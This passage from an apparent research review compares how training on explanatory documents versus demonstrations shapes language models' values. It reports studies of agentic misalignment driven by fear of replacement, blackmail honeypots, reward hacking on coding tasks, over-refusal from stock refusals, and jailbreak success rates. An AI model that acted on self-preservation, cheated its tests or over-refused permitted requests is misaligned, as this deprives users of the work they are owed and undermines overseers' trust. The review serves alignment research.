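### How the benefit of documents changes with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues measured such a curve for agentic misalignment. Their spec addressed the motives behind it. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

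Training on documents about this spec and then on demonstrations cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training runs. Training only on demonstrations with written reasoning, a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, left misalignment at 48% and 14%, respectively.

The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained with the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did.

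At the largest dataset sizes, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment after training on written reasoning alone, and adding the documents no longer made much difference. This could mean that the documents gave only a head start, or that the test had become too easy to distinguish between two good methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents might add little to heavy reasoning training and call for harder tests. Each point on these curves comes from one training run, so the savings are rough estimates.

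The savings also exclude the documents, which total 41 million tokens. Suppose that 2,000 demonstrations with the documents work as well as 80,000 without them. The documents then replace 78,000 demonstrations, so they reduce the total training text only if a demonstration averages more than 41,000,000 ÷ 78,000 ≈ 526 tokens. If 500 demonstrations with the documents matched 20,000 without them, also a 40-fold saving, the average would have to exceed about 2,100 tokens.

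Documents could still be better value, since a developer can reuse them before many rounds of fine-tuning, and demonstrations that need expert review may cost far more per token. But any estimate of efficiency has to include the 41 million tokens.

The Dispatch experiments show the head start more clearly. Baines and colleagues varied how many of the 8,192 demonstrations revealed the clerk's motive, by having the clerk choose the Charter's crew over a cheaper one. GLM-4.5-Air then chose the Charter's crew at these rates:

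| Demonstrations that clearly favour the Charter | Ordinary text only (control) | Charter documents | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 90% | 53 points |
| 164 | 77% | 92% | 15 points |
| 8,192 | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

Training on 164 clear examples gave the control model most of the benefit that the other model had gained from 190 million tokens of documents. The control scored 77%, which is probably a little low because the grading script couldn't parse 11% of its answers. When all the examples were clear, adding the documents didn't improve the result.

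These figures come from clauses that the demonstrations covered. On the two withheld clauses, the documents still gave a 34-point lead after all 8,192 clear examples. More demonstrations of the same five clauses would have been very unlikely to close that gap, since they contain no information about the other two. Explanations are therefore most likely to give a lasting benefit in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

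### Demonstrations that contradict the documents

Real training data contain mistakes, and some of them will reward the wrong motive. To imitate this, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations with cases in which the clerk passed over the Charter's crew for a cheaper one. The share of choices that followed the Charter fell sharply in every model:

| Model | Control, ambiguous only | Charter documents, ambiguous only | Control, 164 replaced | Charter documents, 164 replaced |
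|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |

The documents' lead fell from 53 points to 8 in GLM-4.5-Air and disappeared in the two smaller models. More documents hardly helped, since a GLM-4.5-Air model trained on a billion tokens about the Charter still fell from 89% to 17%.

The 164 replaced examples make up only 2% of the demonstrations, but the rest are ambiguous about motive, and all 164 favour profit. A model that learns from evidence should give them considerable weight, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It is still a warning for developers, who can't be sure that their data contain no such cases.

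The advantage from documents about profit lasted better. When 164 examples favoured the Charter instead, the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The control's rate also fell, from 55% to 9%, so the gap between them stayed at 37 points. Baines and colleagues found this resistance only in GLM-4.5-Air.

They also tried a mixture in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. Although the clear examples were evenly balanced, the inconsistency in the demonstrations was enough to remove most of the effect of both kinds of document.

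### Repeating the test with agentic misalignment

In an appendix, Baines and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Li and colleagues' models. They first re-evaluated the released models and got similar results, which supported the main finding. The rate with documents and demonstrations was 3% in Qwen2.5-32B and 11% in Qwen3-32B, compared with the 5% and 7% originally reported.

To create contradictory data, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a response that violated the spec for each of the 9,963 training questions. A judge kept 9,199 of these. They then replaced a fixed share of the good responses with bad ones and retrained. In Qwen2.5-32B the misalignment rates were:

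| Share of responses that violate the spec | Demonstrations only | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

When 20% of the responses were bad, the rate with documents reached 67%, the same as in the original chat model, which had received neither documents nor demonstrations. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the responses were bad.

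Baines and colleagues conclude that documents reduce the effect of contradictory examples but don't prevent it. With 2% bad responses, the model with documents misbehaved 31% of the time, five times as often as before, but its lead over the model without documents only fell from 38 points to 34. The misbehaviour rate matters to a developer deciding whether to release the model, while the lead matters to a researcher asking whether documents help. Researchers who report that an effect "survives" or "washes out" need to specify which of the two measures they mean.

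The appendix also disputes the evidence of robustness in the original paper. According to Baines and colleagues, one of that paper's figures shows Qwen2.5-32B at about 50% misalignment with documents and no contradictory data, while another shows it at 5% under the same conditions. The released model and their retrained version both match the lower rate. A curve that starts at 50% has little room to rise before it reaches the original model's rate, so it will look flat however much damage the bad examples do.

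### Reinforcement learning on an ambiguous task

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised training on the ambiguous cases with reinforcement learning. They needed a model that could already reason in writing, so they used Gemma 4 26B. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the public chat version, a method called *grafting*.

With supervised training, the Charter documents raised the model's choice of the Charter's crew by 34 points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and models with and without the documents both leaned towards the cheapest crew. When the model could reason before choosing, the documents gave a moderate advantage at the start, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

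The contrast may be smaller than it seems. The paper's full results list 40% with Charter documents and 20% without for what appears to be the same supervised comparison, a lead of 20 points instead of 34. The control model was also trained on 50 million tokens of ordinary text, compared with 190 million tokens about the Charter for the other model.

Part of the reason may be that an ambiguous task gives the same reward whichever rule the model uses. Adding up five quotes is also simpler than working through seven clauses, so a model trained for reward may come to choose by price because it makes fewer mistakes that way. If so, the result would apply to rewards that don't distinguish between motives, and reinforcement learning with a reward that does might preserve the documents' effect.

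### Reinforcement learning that rewards the same values

Kutasov and colleagues tested reinforcement learning of this other kind. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model line:

| Version | Documents about Claude's constitution | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General chat and agent tasks, mostly harmless ones such as coding, with a little safety data |
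| Documents | Yes | The same as the baseline |
| Documents and harmlessness data | Yes | High-quality conversations focused on avoiding harm |
| Documents and values data | Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs, in line with the constitution |

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tracked agentic misalignment, adherence to the constitution and a broader automated assessment throughout. On all three, the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

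The baseline and the version that adds only documents give the cleanest comparison, because they share the same fine-tuning data. The experiment had no version with good conversations but no documents, so the other two versions can't show whether those conversations would have done as well alone. Kutasov and colleagues write that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning. A positive interaction would require the lead to grow, but their shorter account of the experiment reports only that it persisted.

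Some evidence suggests that the advantage would have lasted. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a Haiku-class model, agentic misalignment fell only slightly and levelled off early. More of the same training would probably not have closed the gap, but different training might have. In another experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. Scores on the honeypots improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools and the change added no explanations. A Bare arm that seems to have stopped improving may only need more varied data.

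The reward in these environments also favoured the conduct that the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Later training on unrelated tasks

Much of a model's later training neither supports nor contradicts the values it has learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this with their models trained for compassion towards animals, one on documents and the other on question-and-answer pairs. They gave both models ordinary instruction data with no connection to animals and measured their scores on the animal welfare test again:

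| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The last difference is not statistically significant. These figures fit the paper's abstract, which says the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, better than they fit its conclusion, which calls documents more robust to later fine-tuning.

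Forgetting the documents explains only part of why the lead disappeared. The model trained on them lost 29 points over the first 2,500 examples but gained 4 over the next 2,500, while the other model gained 10. General instruction data also raised the score of a base model with no compassion training, from about 10% to between 17% and 20%. Some of the score therefore reflects skill at answering questions, which later training improves in both models.

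In the same study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared the animal documents with documents about urban density, generated in the same way. The model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than the model trained on the urban density documents, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference was still significant after unrelated fine-tuning. So the subject of the documents had a lasting effect, although the advantage of documents over question-and-answer pairs did not last.

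Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their documents about AI behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results disagree because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that could already chat, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe one of their experiments as starting from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of text could matter as much as the order, since Tice and colleagues included their documents in pretraining.

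*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that values introduced early can last. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch and inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and not at all for the rest.

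After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, every model followed the constitution less well and made riskier choices in moral dilemmas. The models with early reflections still did better than the others on both measures. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training restored most of what all the models had lost. However, early reflections gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which succeeded far more often against every model until the researchers added the safety examples.

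Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the chat data from 0% to 60%. The lead on the constitution and the dilemmas remained at every setting, so it looks more lasting than temporary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, since each reflection both expresses a value and shows an assistant that holds it.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether an advantage lasts seems to depend mostly on what the later training teaches. In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, later training rewarded the values in the documents, and the documents' advantage persisted. In Dispatch, a few examples rewarded the rival motive, and most of the Charter documents' advantage disappeared. OpenAI trained on reasoning tasks unrelated to the documents and found that further reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did.

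A model's existing associations with a behaviour may also affect whether an advantage lasts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. The researchers tried to prevent that by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

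The models trained with documents ended up more misaligned than those trained without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without. Yet when other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but have unpredictable effects when used to override old ones.

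That would fit the results from Dispatch, where the control already tended to choose the cheapest crew. The profit documents reinforced this tendency and kept their lead, while the Charter documents worked against it and lost most of theirs. It would also help explain the success of documents about Claude's constitution, if models already associate a good assistant with most of what the constitution prescribes.

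Size and training settings add further variation. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special context, marked by an invented token. They then trained the models to give dangerous advice in that context and tested them outside it. For a 120-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on the quantity of documents:

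| Tokens of documents | Result outside the special context |
|---|---|
| 10 million | Little effect |
| 300 million | Lowest misalignment: 26% on similar questions, 19% on broader tests |
| 1.8 billion | Misalignment higher again: 38% and 26% |

One possible reason is that models can miss restrictions, as they miss negations, so a very large collection may teach the bad behaviour better than the restrictions on it. Whatever the cause, experimenters can't assume that a benefit will keep growing as they add text.

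The same settings didn't work in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed effects in one with 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their method on the 120-billion-parameter model, so the others may have needed different settings. Likewise, if researchers spend months adjusting the Explained arm and run the Bare arm once with the same settings, some of the Explained arm's lead may come from the tuning, and the lead may disappear on another model. Results in reinforcement learning also varied widely between seeds. With most sets of documents, misalignment spread outside the special context in at least one run.

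Some of the disagreement could come from the measures. A clerk in Dispatch must name one crew, so a small shift in the weight the model gives to price can change many decisions. A judge who grades long answers would record the same shift as a slightly lower score. Varying the price gives a more gradual measure. The 164 contradictory examples made the model with Charter documents sensitive to price, so the 13% average rate at which it followed the Charter combines cheaper cases, where it still did so relatively often, with expensive ones, where it seldom did.

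## Which published comparisons meet these standards?

Comparisons between broad principles and specific instructions go back at least to 2023, when Kundu, Bai and colleagues asked in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* whether a model could learn good conduct from little more than "do what's best for humanity". In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a language model reads two responses to a question and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices are used to train a *preference model*, which scores responses. Reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to earn high scores.

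One preference model learned from specific principles that discouraged five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Another learned from nine general principles about the good of humanity. Both used the same questions and response pairs, so only the principles differed.

The general principles worked slightly less well on questions about these traits. A preference model trained on general principles favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time on questions about an AI's insistence on its own identity, compared with 50% for guessing. But the general principles did better at picking the less harmful of two ordinary replies. They worked well only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters.

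This experiment was clean, but it did not test explanation, because the principles served only to determine which response counted as better, and no model trained on their text. The two sets of principles could also give opposite rankings for the same pair of responses, so the two arms did not always teach the same conduct.

Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants from the same starting point, with the same prompts and number of steps. The assistant trained on general principles and helpfulness data expressed much less interest in power and survival than one trained on the usual constitution, and crowdworkers judged it nearly as harmless. However, it answered "No" to almost every question about opinions or desires, including whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants. Its low score for wanting power therefore partly reflects a reluctance to express any preference.

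### Training a model to reason over a policy

In Constitutional AI, the assistant never trains on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that puts them into the training text. OpenAI placed the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and had a reasoning model think through each request. OpenAI then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that could read the policy.

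In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for things on a pornography site without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies it as a request for help with wrongdoing, which the policy disallows, and refuses. In the published excerpt, the model applies the rule but doesn't discuss why it exists, so teaching a model to reason about a policy is different from teaching it the reasons for it.

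OpenAI's main results compare o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model resisted more jailbreaks while refusing fewer harmless requests. But these models differ in far more than their safety training. OpenAI says earlier models failed partly because they had to answer immediately and partly because they had to infer the policy from labelled examples. Deliberative alignment changes both, so some of its benefit may come from giving the model time to think.

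In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these ingredients in two open models. They fine-tuned each model on the same 500 harmful requests, paired with one of three kinds of response: a stock refusal, reasoning over a detailed policy, or reasoning over a short policy illustrated with cases. The idea of using cases comes from law. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the meaning of a legal rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied facts.

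Jin and colleagues then attacked the models with two jailbreaking methods, PAIR and PAP. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Training responses | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Stock refusals | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning over a detailed policy | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
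| Reasoning over a short policy with cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Cases worked better than the detailed policy in every column, but stock refusals gave the best protection in three of the four. They also made the models much less helpful on safe requests that sound dangerous. All 500 training requests were harmful, so a model could fit the stock refusals perfectly by refusing everything.

The reasoned responses were also far longer than the one-line refusals, and Jin and colleagues found that some of the case-based responses complied with the harmful request. Because of these differences, we can't tell whether the reasoning caused either the weaker protection or the smaller loss of helpfulness.

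Putting the detailed policy in the prompt, without any training, had inconsistent effects. The success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak attack, rose from 44% to 78% in Llama but fell from 84% to 56% in Deepthought, which already reasoned before answering.

### Adding rationales to safety fine-tuning

Written reasoning looks much better in a larger comparison by Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They fine-tuned four base models with and without reasoning before the response, using either ordinary training or training that included safety examples. They then tested the models on 44 categories of harmful request and 20 jailbreaking methods. The table gives the average rate at which the attacks succeeded:

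| Model | Ordinary, no reasoning | Ordinary, with reasoning | Safety, no reasoning | Safety, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 25% | 30% | 7% |

Reasoning made safety training more effective in all four models. It lowered the success rate by 18 points in Llama-2 and 24 in Mistral, but only by about 4 in the other two, which had less room to improve. It also helped in ordinary training, by 8 to 17 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 17 points in ordinary training but only about 4 in safety training. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to write out reasoning, whatever the reasoning is about.

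General competence may also contribute to the safety gains. Mistral, which gained the most safety from reasoning, also improved from 48% to 55% on a general knowledge test, while the other three models changed by less than 2 points. But skill at reasoning is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues tested two versions of Phi-4 trained for strong general reasoning, and they did much worse on safety than models trained with the full method.

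The full method adds a round of preference training that weights the reasoning and the answer separately. Hu and colleagues designed it after examining successful jailbreaks. In about 15% of them, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. They also tried to make the finished models skip their reasoning by adding a marker to the prompt, and the models stayed safe. This suggests that safety did not depend on reasoning during the test, but it doesn't show how much the rationales contributed, because the finished models had also received preference training.

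It is also hard to credit the reasons because the paper's main text does not establish that the safety data with reasons and the safety data without them used the same prompts or demonstrated the same actions. The comparison also has no placebo of equal length.

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared their fine-tuning method with RATIONAL, a baseline that trains models on explicit reasoning about safety. They had each model rewrite sensitive requests to bring out a legitimate need, then rewrite its own answers to meet that need. They then fine-tuned the model on the original requests and its improved answers.

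The results of the two methods differed significantly in five of the study's seven models, but several things could explain the difference. Each model wrote the SHARD answers it would train on, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote the rationales for every model. A judge also discarded any SHARD answer that it did not rate more helpful than the original, and the same judge scored the test. Two independent judges agreed with the first when they compared SHARD with the original answers, which makes bias less likely. The study is better evidence about the value of improving answers than about the value of rationales.

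### Four ethical theories applied to the same requests

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, kept the training prompts the same and changed the ethical theory behind the responses. They began with a version of Mistral-7B that was trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. A larger model criticised and rewrote such answers under one of four constitutions:

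- **Consequentialist:** judge an action by its outcomes.
- **Deontological:** follow moral duties regardless of the outcome.
- **Virtue-ethical:** cultivate virtues such as honesty and justice.
- **Subordinate:** accept the goals and authority of humans.

Each model trained on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. Some training sets covered many kinds of harm, while narrow ones covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Even the least safe of the narrowly trained models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

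The best constitution depended on how much the test cases differed from the training cases. The virtue-ethical model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. A ranking based on familiar cases may therefore not hold for unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements, many of them about ethics. Although the training data was only a few hundred answers to harmful requests, consequentialist training made the models' answers more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the reverse. The results for the other two constitutions were less informative, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics and the broadly trained subordinate model hedged too much.

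These statements measure endorsement rather than action. The study also had no arm with safe responses written without a constitution, so it can't show whether an ethical theory adds anything to ordinary refusals. It mainly provides evidence that responses to the same prompts can teach different values when different principles shape the responses.

### How far rewarding behaviour can go

Most of the Bare arms in these studies train on fairly plain refusals, which may be too easy to beat. In June 2026, OpenAI published a much stronger behaviour-based method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. They rewarded beneficial behaviour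 in these conversations. They also trained a baseline model on standard data only, using the same amount of computation. Neither model had earlier training on synthetic documents, so neither depended on explanatory documents.

The trait model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and performance fell significantly on three.

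A narrower version used only conversations about health for the 5%. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

Kutasov and colleagues' advice data did not show whether a wide range of situations would help without good reasons in the responses. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a similar question by keeping the trait conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven, so the situations alone were not enough in this experiment.

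Two checks make the result more convincing. The trait model refused more often in the alignment evaluations (24% versus 13%), but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user data, which are less likely to look like tests, although the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

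The model's general ability also rose, by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on software engineering tasks. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the training did no damage, but in a study of values, it also means that greater competence could explain some of the gains.

The evidence that the gains last is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait model on bad medical advice, and its alignment scores fell much less than those of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

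The study doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, because the rewarded replies often contain reasons, such as a warning that stopping a sedative suddenly can cause seizures, and no arm removes them. It does show that well-chosen rewards can produce broad improvement without documents about principles. An Explained arm that beats stock refusals might therefore not beat a Bare arm trained with similarly well-chosen rewards.

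### How the comparisons measure up

The table covers comparisons between ways of training language models' values or conduct. It leaves out work on mathematics, factual beliefs and prompting. A dagger (†) marks comparisons between text that gives reasons and text that gives fewer or none. The unmarked comparisons are between different values, documents, rewards or formats.

A study meets the capability standard if it shows that general competence is an unlikely explanation for its result, for instance by training another arm on a different value. A study that only includes a capability benchmark is rated "partly met". The last standard requires repeated training runs, or a test of whether the effect persists under further or contradictory training. "Not reported" means that the published account has too little information to judge.

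| Comparison | Same behaviour demonstrated | Text and computation matched | Tests new in kind | Capability separated | Repeated or stress-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues: preference models with specific or general principles | Partly met: same response pairs, different labels | Met: same questions and pairs | Partly met: related traits, ordinary harms | Partly met: each led on different tests | Partly met: several model sizes |
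| Kundu and colleagues: assistants trained on those preferences | Not met: rewards favour different replies | Met: same prompts and steps | Partly met: new conversations, stated views | Partly met: helpfulness scored separately | Not reported |
| OpenAI: deliberative alignment, o1 against other models | Not met: models differ throughout | Not reported | Partly met: new kinds of jailbreak | Not met: o1 also reasons better | Not reported |
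| Jin and colleagues†: stock refusals or policy reasoning | Not met: some reasoned examples comply | Not met: refusals much shorter | Partly met: jailbreaks, harmless lookalikes | Not met: no control for these arms | Partly met: two models |
| Hu and colleagues†: safety training with or without reasoning | Not reported in main text | Not met: no length control | Partly met: many jailbreaks | Partly met: knowledge test, reasoning models | Partly met: four models |
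| Manoranjan and colleagues†: improved answers or rationales | Not met: answers selected for helpfulness | Not met: different authors and text | Not met: mainly the same prompt sets | Not met: no control for competence | Partly met: seven models |
| Del Pinal and colleagues: four constitutions | Partly met: same prompts, different answers | Partly met: same number of examples | Met: other harms, abstract ethics | Partly met: two clear shifts out of four | Partly met: broad and narrow sets |
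| Jagadeesh and colleagues: trait data or standard data | Not met: baseline lacks the conversations | Met: same computation | Met: other domains and formats | Partly met: abilities also rose | Partly met: weak baseline for later training |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues: trait rewards or helpfulness rewards | Not met: different conduct rewarded | Met: same conversations | Met: independent evaluations | Partly met: capability tests only | Not reported |
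| Kutasov and colleagues†: honeypot refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | Partly met: same filter, better conduct | Partly met: same number of transcripts | Not met: test resembles training | Not met: better judgment could explain it | Partly met: some results repeated |
| Kutasov and colleagues: advice with or without rewriting | Not met: advice may improve | Partly met: same prompts, more editing | Met: advice to agent tasks | Not met: better judgment could explain it | Partly met: steps removed in turn |
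| Kutasov and colleagues: constitution documents or none | Partly met: same chats, but stories show conduct | Not met: documents add text | Met: blackmail not in the constitution | Not met: no documents on another value | Met: lead lasted through later training |
| Kutasov and colleagues: documents or question-and-answer pairs | Met: nearly identical content | Partly met: similar text | Not met: questions about the constitution | Not met: mostly tests recall | Not reported |
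| Li and colleagues: two explanations of the cheese preferences | Met: identical conversations | Partly met: both get documents, but no version without reasons | Met: art, transport, politics | Met: each value had its own effect | Met: four runs, later repeats mixed |
| Li and colleagues: documents before demonstrations, or none | Partly met: documents may show conduct | Not met: 41 million extra tokens | Met: chats to agent tasks | Not met: no documents on another value | Met: four runs, contradictory data |
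| Li and colleagues†: rules, subrules or explained values | Partly met: same rules, responses may differ | Met: same token count | Met: chats to agent tasks | Partly met: subrules are equally detailed | Partly met: two models |
| Baines and colleagues: Charter or profit documents | Met: identical demonstrations | Partly met: shared plans, uneven controls | Partly met: same task, new conflict | Met: opposite documents, opposite choices | Met: three models, contradictory data |
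| Baines and colleagues: clauses never demonstrated | Partly met: documents contain worked cases | Partly met: control read ordinary text | Met: withheld rules | Partly met: no gain on other clauses | Partly met: two models, single runs |
| Baines and colleagues: worked or descriptive documents | Not met: examples differ by design | Met: same token count | Met: withheld rules | Not met: no control for competence | Partly met: two experiments, single runs |
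| Baines and colleagues†: a motive added to fixed demonstrations | Met: same assignment line | Partly met: neutral remark as placebo | Partly met: same task, new conflict | Partly met: rival motives lead to different choices | Not met: one model size |
| Kim and Kim†: refusals with specific, generic or no reasons | Met: same refusal first | Partly met: specific and generic reasons match | Partly met: harmless lookalikes, jailbreaks | Not met: test depends on understanding | Partly met: two models |
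| Dubiński and colleagues: insecure code with or without a stated purpose | Partly met: same code, different act | Met: only the request changes | Met: unrelated questions | Partly met: secure-code control | Met: seven runs |
| OpenAI: aligned or misaligned documents | Not met: opposite conduct by design | Met: same number of documents | Met: chats and agent tasks | Partly met: similar general abilities | Met: long later training |
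| Tice and colleagues: aligned or misaligned documents | Not met: opposite conduct by design | Partly met: third arm had neither set | Not met: questions close to the documents | Partly met: opposite shifts at first | Met: later chat training |
| Google DeepMind: trait documents and chats | Not met: original model had neither | Not reported | Met: four unfamiliar settings | Partly met: general abilities tracked | Not reported |
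| Brazilek and Tidmarsh: animal documents or question-and-answer pairs | Not met: different content | Not met: 27 times more text | Partly met: questions, some about humans | Partly met: urban-density documents | Met: lead vanished in later training |
| Minder and colleagues: reflections in pretraining or none | Not met: reflections show an assistant's values | Partly met: same later training | Partly met: dilemmas and jailbreaks | Not met: no reflections on other subjects | Met: varied later training |
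| Jose and Stastny: documents excusing reward hacking, or none | Partly met: same later coding tasks | Not met: other runs lacked such documents | Met: wider misalignment | Partly met: other documents shifted ethical stances | Met: four and five runs |

No comparison meets all five standards. The cheese experiment comes closest, meeting four, but it has no arm without reasons. Among the rows marked with a dagger, Li and colleagues' comparison of three specs does best, meeting two standards in full and the other three in part.

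Only two of the 28 comparisons meet the capability standard, the fewest for any standard. They are the cheese experiment and the comparison between Charter and profit documents, and neither tests whether giving reasons works better than leaving them out. The next fewest, five, meet the standard of matching the demonstrated behaviour.

Baines and colleagues ran the best test of adding a reason while keeping behaviour identical. They kept the clerk's assignment line word for word, although the reason was only a brief remark about motive. The comparison of the three specs is the best model for matching text, since it tested explained values against an equally long set of useful rules. Jagadeesh and colleagues went furthest in testing new kinds of situation when they trained on health conversations and measured cheating on code. On the last standard, Dubiński and colleagues ran the most repeats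 of a single condition, and Baines and colleagues ran the most probing tests with contradictory data.

Some verdicts could change if developers released more data. Kutasov and colleagues published too few excerpts to show how often fuller reasoning came with more constructive conduct in their training set. OpenAI's deliberative alignment used internal policies, so outsiders can't tell how often the policy text gave reasons for its rules. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe 95% of the trait model's training data only as a standard mixture, and some of their evaluations are internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the training data and tests overlap.

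## What would a comparison that met every standard look like?

No published comparison meets all five standards, but a single experiment could, because earlier studies have worked out most of the parts. This section proposes a protocol that combines those parts, though nobody has run it as a whole. It takes its structure from Dispatch, which uses an invented world, written rules, and a choice that a script can score. The idea of testing reasons against extra subrules comes from Li and colleagues.

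### The setting

Imagine a chain of islands where AI clerks keep the logs of public water stations. Ferry crews read the logs to decide how much water to carry. The value is that people who were not present must be able to rely on the log, and eight rules serve it. The demonstrations cover six of them:

- Enter a reading under the day somebody took it.
- Mark a late entry as late.
- Copy the figure without rounding.
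- Record a missed reading as missed.
- Name the person who took the reading.
- Correct a mistake on a new line and leave the old one visible.

Two more rules appear only in the documents. If two gauges disagree, the clerk must enter both figures. If a correction changes a reading, the clerk must notify the crews who have already used the old one.

Each scenario contains the station keeper's notes and four possible entries, with the number of hours the station must close after each. The clerk replies with one line naming an entry. Suppose the keeper forgot Friday's reading and took it on Monday. The honest entry goes under Monday, marked as late. In the demonstrations, the honest entry also closes the station for the shortest time, so the clerk could be choosing it out of honesty or to keep the station open. In a diagnostic scenario, the honest entry closes the station for four hours, while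 a false entry under Friday doesn't close it at all.

The reasons go into documents rather than responses, so every arm can train on an identical set of 8,000 demonstrations. Every arm's documents state all eight rules and include the same worked cases of the six demonstrated rules, because purely descriptive documents had much less effect in Dispatch. No document contains a worked case of the other two rules.

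### The arms

| Arm | What its documents add to the rules | What a comparison with the Explained arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
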